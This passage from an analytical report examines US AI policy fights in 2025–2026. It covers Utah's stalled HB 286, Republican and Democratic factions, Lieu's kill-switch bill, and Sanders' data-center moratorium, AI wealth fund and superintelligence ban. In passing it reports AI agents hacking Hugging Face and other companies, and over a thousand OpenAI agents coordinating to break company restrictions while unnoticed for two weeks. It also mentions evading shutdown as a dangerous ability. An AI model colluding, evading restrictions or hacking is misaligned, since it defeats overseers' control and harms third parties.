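Supporters felt betrayed because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. An opinion article in the Utah newspaper Deseret News (2026) called the exception a compromise with Trump voters who had opposed the order, and accused the White House of abruptly going back on it. A week after the memo, Cox told a governors' summit in Washington that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

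Republican lawmakers from several states then wrote to the administration that state AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles" (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). They pointed to the exceptions in Trump's own order and described state bills as a way to hold the technology industry accountable, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

Even so, HB 286 never got a final vote. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader of the Utah House, moved to set it aside. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it."

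McKay may overstate the White House's influence. According to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), Republican leaders in Utah already objected to regulating how companies develop AI, though they were willing to regulate how people use it, because they feared that developers would leave the country for places with looser laws. Fiefia replied that his bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. But a duty to plan for safety would achieve little unless it changed how a company develops its models, so his colleagues' doubt was reasonable even if the duty is worthwhile.

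Other AI bills kept advancing in Utah after the memo, including one that would have required chatbots to offer crisis resources to users who express suicidal thoughts. This suggests that HB 286 failed because of the duties it placed on large developers, although the White House never said so. Child safety can win votes for an AI bill in a Republican state, but in Utah it did not win enough to pass the safety rules for frontier developers as well.

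### DeSantis and the Florida House

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted AI laws, but legislators from his own party held back. In December 2025 he proposed what he called a bill of rights for AI, which included parental controls on children's use of chatbots, a ban on using AI in place of licensed therapists, and a rule that companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI. He also wanted to protect residents from paying for data centers through their electricity bills. He had already denounced federal preemption of state AI laws as a subsidy to large technology companies.

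These proposals are about consumers, children and local communities. They would have placed few requirements on how frontier developers test models for catastrophic risks, so they are weak evidence that DeSantis shares Hawley's larger fears.

The Florida House, which Republicans control, spent two years deferring to the federal government on AI, as Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*. Congress did not pass the rules Floridians were waiting for. In November 2026 the chamber's new speaker, Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the technology's dangers as urgent. DeSantis will be out of office by the time they can act, because his final term ends in January 2027.

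### Mike Rogers and the other candidates

The most surprising convert was Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who in August 2026 backed a pause on building data centers in the state. He had earlier praised the White House's plan for a national AI framework, saying in Rogers for Senate's *Rogers Applauds White House AI Framework*, "The choice is simple: lead the charge or fall behind."

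In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within as little as six months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Rogers said the warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up, Basu reported. He also called for a "national security framework" for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026).

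Rogers had an electoral reason to take this position. The race was close, and his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, had called for a pause in AI development a few days earlier, as the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause* reported. But Rogers kept his position after Trump called the danger a hoax. At a forum in Detroit on October 20, he and El-Sayed both said that AI could be dangerous without federal guardrails (Solis, 2026, *Rogers, El-Sayed outline differing approaches to tariffs and AI*). If Rogers had thought the position was losing him Republican votes, he would probably have dropped it by then.

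Few Republican candidates went as far. In Texas, Ken Paxton campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and on limiting AI bots' contact with children, but took no position on the safety risks of advanced AI, ABC News found. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for their utility use. According to *Trump’s Call to ‘Let Data Reign’ Clashes with Republicans’ Caution* (Bobic, 2026), many others promised to pause new data centers, even though Trump had said that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor".

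A pause on data centers could slow AI a little, but a company refused permission in Michigan can build in another state, and developers can still train whatever they like on the computers they already have. Candidates who supported a pause were mostly responding to complaints about electricity and land, so their pledges are weak evidence of their views on catastrophic risk. As of mid-September, few campaign advertisements mentioned such risks, and the exception Lesniewski (2026) cited in *At the Races* came from Warner, a Democrat.

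### How many votes the group has

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers openly disagreed with Trump's "hoax" remark, telling the news channel MS NOW that they take AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Congress has about 270 Republicans, so a dozen is less than one in twenty, though more would no doubt have said the same if asked. Lawmakers also risk much less by saying this than by voting against the president.

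Few votes have tested these Republicans. In mid-September 2026, Roll Call reported that none of the main frontier safety bills had enough support to reach the floor of either chamber, and Utah's HB 286 never got a final vote. A measure on data centers and energy costs failed in a Senate vote on September 30, according to *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026), but that dispute was about electricity prices. Nobody can say how many Republicans would support a frontier safety bill that Trump opposed, because leaders have not made them choose.

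The group's defenders can credit it with stopping legislation, even if it attracts attention and passes almost none of its own. Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws and failed both times. Blackburn helped defeat the first attempt, the ten-year limit that the Senate rejected 99 to 1, though that margin doesn't measure the group's size.

Much of the difference between blocking and passing legislation comes from the number of Senate votes each requires. Republicans began 2025 with 53 senators and Democrats had 47, including two independents who sit with them. The first attempt was part of a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority, so four Republicans voting with every Democrat were enough to remove it. To pass an ordinary safety bill, the same Democrats would have needed 13 Republican senators, or 20 to override a Trump veto.

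Even the group's victories were incomplete, because Trump then went after state AI laws by executive order.

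## Democrats who want binding federal rules alongside innovation

Several Democrats who specialize in technology want American companies to keep leading the world in AI and want Congress to place legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. The best known in the House are Ted Lieu of California, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer of Virginia. Senators Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and John Hickenlooper of Colorado take a similar view. Lieu said in February 2025 that America can lead in AI "and at the same time have it be responsible innovation that is safe" (Axios' *What we're hearing House Dems on AI* (2025)).

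These Democrats differ on how much a law should demand. A 2024 bill from Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, would have had a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors of AI systems. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to require a "kill switch" in frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, have been working on a successor to a bill they got through committee in the previous Congress. They had not released it by mid-September 2026, Roll Call reported.

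### Why they want a law

Speaker Johnson and David Sacks say AI companies can restrain themselves. These Democrats doubt it, because a company that slows down alone, like North in the earlier example, falls behind its rivals. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, according to the Associated Press's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). An executive risks little by agreeing in public, but if the three men meant it, they had reason to welcome a law that bound them all.

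Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Senate that month that strong federal standards must come with "independent testing and real safeguards for the American people".

A second argument is that clear rules build trust. Outsiders can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, since both say their models are safe. If an independent body checks those claims, the careful developer can prove its claim. Hickenlooper's slogan for this is "trust but verify". Trahan wants the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". The commercial argument is fairly weak, because businesses and consumers adopted AI quickly without any such law. The argument is stronger for dangers that customers never see, such as a model that would help someone make a weapon.

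Lieu has also argued that a statute can bind an unwilling president. In early 2025 he wanted Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, because "then the executive branch has to execute it". Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was easy to do because Congress had never passed its rules into law. But officials who dislike a law can still enforce it badly. Michael Moore, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts, said he didn't necessarily trust the Trump administration to carry out a federal AI law responsibly, according to *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026). A duty to publish safety information protects against poor enforcement better than a duty to report it privately to an agency, because journalists, researchers and state officials can read what a company publishes.

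### Rules for the largest developers only

Trahan has said her approach would address the dangers "without smothering American innovation". She and her allies would do this by putting the heaviest duties on a few large developers. They give the same answer to Republicans who object that compliance costs favor the biggest companies.

Suppose, as an invented example, that safety testing, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. If the law applied only above $500 million in revenue, the start-up would spend nothing. But a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to spend about 4 percent of its revenue on compliance, and might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Congress could reduce this problem by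 phasing in the duties as a company grows. Concern about compliance costs is therefore a better argument for designing the threshold carefully than for having no law.

Exempting smaller developers creates a different problem, which a Democratic governor raised when he vetoed a safety bill.

### Newsom's veto and signature

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue those that did not. In his veto message Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk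 setting or with sensitive data. He asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do instead, and did not argue for waiting until a catastrophe had happened.

A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which mainly requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He said that California could protect its communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that "this legislation strikes that balance." He also cited the experts' advice and the lack of a federal law.

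Newsom's stated reasons are hard to reconcile fully with the law he signed, which also depends on size. The larger change was from requiring developers to take precautions, backed by lawsuits, to requiring disclosure. Newsom's defenders could say that a disclosure law is less likely to create a false sense of security, since it doesn't imply that anyone has found a model safe. His objection to size thresholds also applies to Trahan's approach. New dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, but smaller developers may be able to match those models a year or two later, when they would still be exempt.

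Jared Polis of Colorado has been more cautious than Newsom. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a task force he convened drafted changes to the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination, after disputes over liability and scope had long delayed a deal. Because that law concerns unfair decisions about individuals, Polis's efforts to weaken it are weak evidence of his views on catastrophic risk.

### The House Democratic Commission

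Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democratic leader in the House, set up the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy in December 2025. Its co-chairs are Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrats on the House science and energy committees, are ex officio co-chairs. In the announcement, published by Lofgren's office as *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), Jeffries praised the industry's "brilliance and ingenuity" and then spoke of the need to stop bad actors from misusing AI.

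One of the commission's tasks is to "Craft the Democratic policy and legislative agenda on AI", according to *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office. Because the commission is a party group and not a committee of Congress, it can't send a bill to the House floor and can only persuade Jeffries and other Democrats to adopt its ideas.

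In January 2026 the Revolving Door Project (2026), which monitors corporate influence on government, and 11 other groups on the left told Jeffries that his appointments undermined Democrats' ability to champion AI regulation. They wrote that Lofgren and Lieu had opposed major bills to rein in large technology companies, and that Lofgren had sided with Google against California safety legislation. They also cited Lofgren's campaign donations from the industry and her financial and family ties to it. They added that Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly agenda for a group of centrist Democrats.

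Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, introduced a bill to loosen rules on banks' use of AI. He also said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs". He held stock worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology giants that wanted to block state AI laws, according to Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025).

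Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported Foushee's reply that the commission would try to spread AI's benefits to all Americans. She also cited her own record on antitrust and civil rights. An unnamed House Democratic aide defended the moderate approach, saying that simply condemning data centers would make the party seem as "myopic and one-sided as Republicans are".

The co-chairs' ties are a good reason to examine their proposals, especially on antitrust, where a rule could directly reduce the value of Gottheimer's shares. But those ties have predicted the co-chairs' positions on frontier models poorly. Lieu's shutdown bill would give the government more direct power over a model than a disclosure law would. And in June 2026, the commission opposed a bill that would have given the companies some of the relief they wanted from state laws.

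### Why the commission rejected Trahan's draft

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, negotiated that bill in the spring of 2026 without the explicit approval of Democratic leaders, while the commission worked on a plan for Democrats alone. "I have not been read in," Lieu said of their talks in May. An unnamed senior Democrat complained of "undermining the caucus's position on AI", although House Democrats had not agreed on a position.

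On June 4 the two released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer rejected it the same day. They wrote that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many organizations they had consulted thought it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026).

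The three co-chairs did not name a clause they objected to. The most likely one is the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO labor federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the override. Gottheimer had been open to some kind of override six months earlier, so the terms probably mattered more to him than the principle. Rivalry may also have been a factor, since the commission was writing a competing plan and Trahan was one of several members interested in the leadership post that Lieu expected to leave.

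They also disagreed about timing. Lieu said that passing a law requires consensus and promised that the commission would have a framework ready for Jeffries by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". Trahan thought the danger was too urgent to wait for an election. She asked how she could tell voters that "we were just waiting until we had the gavels" if a catastrophe came first.

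Lieu was right that his party would win the House, and Democrats can now decide which bills get a vote. But they will still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes, as they did in June, so waiting solved only part of the problem. Waiting may not have lost them much either. Steve Scalise, the House Republican majority leader, also declined to back the draft, so it would probably have stalled even with the commission's support.

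Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require independent safety reviews and reports of dangerous incidents, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office.

### The debate of September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Amodei gave his warning, House Democrats demanded action at once. On September 13, Jeffries said that Congress must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Then 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort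 on AI rules*, 2026).

Trahan and Beyer wrote to House leaders on September 16 that Congress should respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Lieu and Foushee signed, as did Obernolte and two other Republicans. The commission's quarrel with Trahan had evidently eased, though the signers asked generally for action on dozens of bipartisan bills and did not have to choose among them.

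Democrats had trouble choosing among their AI proposals and would have had no agreed bill to put before Johnson if he had canceled the recess. That week Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, while Lieu promoted his kill switch proposal. Cantwell opposed overriding state law if the federal standard was too weak, and some other Democrats disliked the override in Trahan's bill.

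Democrats had no plan for AI safety and job losses to show voters, though Barack Obama had already told them to prepare one. At a private fundraiser with Jeffries in early September, Obama said that companies' rapid development of AI "can be dangerous" without stronger oversight, according to The News International's *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it's too late* (2026). He suggested that Democrats tell voters "Here's our plan for safety" and work out specifically where AI would displace jobs. His office later released a transcript.

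In August, Axios criticized the party for offering "an assortment of one-off proposals", mostly from its left wing, and leaving voters with no idea what most Democrats wanted. Moderates also had proposals, but some were far from becoming law. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed that technology companies pay into a fund for retraining workers, then said he had no immediate plans to introduce legislation, according to another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government*. Greg Sargent wrote in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI Is So Unnerving* (2026) that most Democrats had more or less the right position but argued for it too narrowly.

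Democrats had some excuse, since a minority party can't bring a bill to the House floor, and a detailed plan would have given the industry's super PACs something to attack before the midterms. In July Lieu blamed Republicans, saying he knew of no law that their House leaders had passed that term with "any guardrails on AI" (The Hill's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026)). His claim is true of frontier models but too sweeping overall, because the Take It Down Act covers intimate images made with AI.

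Democrats have had less reason to hold back since the election. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of press coverage from Ted Lieu's office, reports that Lieu said in November he wanted to pass his kill-switch bill before the new Congress met. The page also includes an article in which critics call such proposals "more political theater than workable policy". Their criticism has some technical basis, since a developer can switch off a model on its own computers but not a stolen copy. In the Senate, Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a special committee, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

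In early December there was still no public sign of the framework Lieu had promised by the end of the year. He could keep that promise by giving it to Jeffries privately, but other Democrats would then have little chance to debate it before they take control on January 3.

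## The Democratic left: halting or part-owning the AI industry

Lieu, Trahan and their allies would let AI companies keep building as long as they met certain requirements. Democrats further to the left want the public to own part of the companies and to decide whether they may build at all. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, leads this group. He has worked with House Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Between March and September 2026, Sanders proposed a halt to data center construction, a public fund that would own half of each large AI company, and a ban on superintelligence.

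### Who made AI, and who agreed to the risk

The case for public ownership starts with the material developers used to train their models. Sanders said in June that "every tweet that you send out, every email that you send out" is part of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. He argues that the people who wrote this material should share in the wealth it produces, which now goes to a few owners. In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, he puts the combined wealth of the eight richest Americans, all of whom he calls "AI oligarchs", at more than $2.9 trillion. That is more than the poorest 59 percent of households own together.

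This argument supports paying the public something better than it supports any particular amount. Training data is useless without chips, electricity and engineers, and Sanders does not show that the public's contribution amounts to half. People in other countries also wrote much of the material, but his fund would pay only Americans.

Sanders also objects that a few companies are exposing everyone to a danger nobody agreed to. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. His office adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Casar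 said cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

The presidential election probably gave voters little say over AI. A Republican could answer that the winner had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, but few people can have chosen a president because of two sentences on AI in a party platform, and the models of 2026 did not exist when they voted.

### A halt to data center construction

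Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on March 25 as its only sponsor, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version on June 24. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, so fewer than one in twenty House Democrats had signed on. Neither chamber was likely to advance the bill, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

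The bill would ban building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones from the day it became law. The ban would cover any site that trains or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Existing centers could keep running.

To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and meet three sets of conditions. The government would have to review and approve AI products before release. Workers would have to benefit from AI through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them.

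This list reflects the sponsors' strategy. Companies that dislike regulation now get what they want whenever Congress does nothing. Under the moratorium, inaction would hurt them, so they would have a strong reason to ask lawmakers for a deal. A later Congress could repeal the halt outright, but it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's approval.

The secretary of energy would enforce the halt by demanding documents, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. It would also ban exports of AI chips and related hardware to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean almost every country, including allies.

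### A public half-share in the companies

On June 18, Sanders released his plan for a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns. Alaska has one, built on oil revenue, that paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's bill had no number yet, and he said he was still talking to other senators about it, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

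The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each company would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. The tax would apply to chipmakers, data center operators and robot makers as well as developers of large models. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, though large corporate separations usually take a year or more. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the split.

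A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion has a billion shares at $1,000 each. It issues another billion shares and gives them to the fund. The company receives no money for them, so it is still worth about $1 trillion and each share is now worth about $500. A founder who owned 20 percent now owns 10 percent. If the company pays $20 billion in dividends that year, the fund receives $10 billion, or about $29 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

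The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, which comes to $25 billion for its stake in this company. Because the fund could not sell its shares, the money would have to come from dividends, and the company would need to pay $50 billion across all shareholders to cover it. Companies without profits rarely pay dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable. His office estimates a fund worth $7 trillion and a payment of more than $1,000 a person in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The estimate's arithmetic is right, but the payment depends on dividends that many of the companies can't yet afford.

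The fund's votes would matter sooner than its money. With half the shares, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, though it could not win a vote if every other shareholder opposed it. Since some shareholders never vote, it would usually win. Founders could not protect themselves with special shares that carry extra votes, because the company would have to issue the fund an equal number. On a board of ten, the fund would probably fill five seats.

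A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would choose four members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the House speaker. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will hold both posts from January 2027, so if the bill were law by then, Trump would have to choose from Democrats' lists. The commission's representatives on company boards could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

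One clause limits how the commission could use this power against catastrophic risk, because it bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. The rule protects competition, but it might also stop the commission from telling all frontier developers to delay their next models at the same time. If so, North and South, the two companies in the earlier example, would have a common owner that could not legally solve their problem.

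A company that underpaid the tax would owe shares as if the rate were 60 percent, and one that filed no return would owe an extra $1 million.

Public ownership could also make the government a more lenient regulator. If a new safety rule cut the value of all the companies by 10 percent, then on Sanders's figures the fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $6.3 trillion. The yearly payment would fall from about $1,030 to about $925 a person, a loss of roughly $400 for a family of four. Voters would notice that loss, but they would not see a disaster that the rule prevented. The commission's duty to promote public safety only partly addresses this worry, because Congress would both write the safety laws and spend the money. Sanders's defenders can reply that the government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and regulates companies anyway, though half of a company is a much larger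 stake.

The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, argues that government ownership would put federal officials in the boardroom, slowing innovation and depriving consumers of new products. But when a pollster described the idea in a June survey, about seven in ten people said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, Fortune (2026) reported.

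### Trump's version of a public stake

On June 5, days after Sanders previewed his bill in the New York Times, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them. "There are concepts where pieces could be given to the American public," he said, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner".

Trump and Sanders agreed on little except that the public should profit from AI. Trump spoke of companies giving up "pieces" in a deal with the president, and his remarks, as Roll Call reported them, don't mention a percentage, a tax or votes. Sanders wants Congress to take half of the companies by law, mainly for the power to stop things. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund, and Dario Amodei had suggested taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. Sanders said he would go further than Sam Altman and let the public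 "stand up and say no". The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) judged that he had gone far beyond anything the White House or the AI laboratories had suggested.

Trump's interest makes some public stake more likely, but it doesn't bring Sanders's votes and board seats any closer.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their third proposal on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

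The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence someone built.

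In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to break or get around the rules. They compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. He was speaking for himself, not for Google. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns on AI safety as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for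 taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### China, relocation and an unclear line

Trump made the main objection to a ban at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, and he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the ban would determine who built superintelligence first but would not prevent it from being built.

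Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, and Sanders urged Trump to raise it with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". But the American pause would take effect without an agreement. Sanders's moratorium bill quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters of slowing down, but both men had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. Neither Sanders bill contains that condition. The sponsors' better answer to the concern about other countries is the moratorium bill's ban on chip exports, which could slow Chinese developers too.

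Companies might also move abroad. Policy analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the fund would put American firms at a disadvantage and push development overseas. Sanders anticipated this in the tax rules. A company that moved its headquarters to Ireland, for example, would still owe the tax if its old shareholders still owned more than half of the company, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, assets or income. The rules make an exception for a company with substantial business in its new country, and they don't cover an engineer who leaves to found a new company abroad. The moratorium's export ban would make it harder to move data centers, as long as the best chips are American.

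The hardest objection to answer is that the ban's scope is unclear. Gizmodo noted that "superintelligence" is a nebulous term. Most people who use it mean AI that far exceeds human ability, but Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" it across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A model that equals professionals at programming, translation and medical diagnosis arguably already meets that description. News reports on the bill itself mention only AI that exceeds people, so the sponsors may have narrowed the wording. They also added a ban on systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, which read literally would apply to a poker program that can bluff.

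The sponsors can reply that Congress often passes broad language and leaves an agency to turn it into tests, and that their department would have a board of scientists to help. Experts can test for some of the traits, such as helping to design a biological weapon. Leaving the tests to an agency works well for licensing but less well for prison terms, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't tell people clearly what it forbids.

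### Which danger moves which member

Sanders worries about both jobs and extinction. He defended the fund mostly by talking about jobs, privacy and mental health, and the ban by talking about machines that people can't control. He had raised the risk of extinction before September, since his moratorium bill in March cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

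Ocasio-Cortez has spoken of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Her office's summary of what AI must not threaten also ends with "long-term economic and social stability" in place of "the future of humanity", the phrase in Sanders's bill. Casar is closer to Sanders's September position. In August, he led House Democrats in asking for hearings on AI agents that had hacked other companies, according to Gizmodo, and he said that superintelligence could lead to the deaths of Americans. He was not among the nine original cosponsors of the data center moratorium.

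It is hard to tell why those nine signed, because the bill combines every concern in one list of conditions. A member worried about electricity costs could vote to end the halt once data centers paid for their own power, even without any rule on frontier models, while a member who fears extinction would have to hold out for the safety review.

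## How far party predicts the views of lawmakers and voters

Party does not determine a person's views on AI. Cruz and Hawley disagree about it though both are Republicans, as do Gottheimer and Ocasio-Cortez, who are both Democrats. In Congress, party predicts fairly well who wants more regulation, but it predicts poorly who expects AI to become very powerful. Among voters, party makes little difference to answers on broad questions about safety, but a large difference when a question mentions Trump.

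### Two ways of sorting Congress

In June 2026, Mathur of NOTUS found enough statements and bills to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. (Her counts of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) She usually classed members as critical of AI if they had sponsored stronger safeguards, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to speed up AI. She classed nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as critical and fewer than 15 percent as positive. The Republican figures were roughly the reverse.

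Adding back the dozen or so Democrats she reclassified after hearing from their offices would raise the critical share to nearly 70 percent. Only one Democrat she had called positive objected, and the only Republican request came from a staffer who said their boss was very positive, not mixed. Some Democrats who want safeguards evidently worry about looking hostile to the technology, while Republicans don't seem to worry about looking too friendly to it.

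Mathur calls her method subjective. Fewer than one in five of the members she classified gave her an interview or a statement, so most of the labels depend on her reading alone. A bigger problem is that her categories combine members' opinions of AI with their opinions of regulation. Lieu wants American companies to lead the world in AI but also wants a kill switch, and neither "critical" nor "positive" describes him well. Because the parties disagree about regulation in general, a measure based partly on views on regulation will show a party divide even if members feel much the same about the technology.

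In another 2026 project, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements about AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It also scored the member's concern about existential risk and about competition with China. The project compared these scores with a standard rating of how liberal or conservative each member is.

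Awareness of AGI was rare and unrelated to ideology. Claude found nothing substantial about AI from 151 members, and only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names, ten Republicans and eleven who are Democrats or sit with them. Most scores on existential risk formed no pattern, but the members with the strongest concern were mostly Democrats. Ten of the eleven on the Democratic side of the list showed at least some concern about safety, compared with only four of the ten Republicans, even counting doubtful cases. The other six Republicans spoke mainly about beating China.

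GPT-4o's scores are noisy, and with so few names, three or four mistakes would change the result. The method also can't detect worries that members keep private.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but that it is now a race. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too large to ignore. Both men think AI may be enormously powerful, but they draw opposite conclusions about what government should do. Party is therefore a better predictor of which remedy a member prefers than of whether the member has noticed the problem. Explaining how capable AI has become may not win Republican votes for a safety law, since a Republican who is convinced may want to build it faster.

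### Before the national parties took sides

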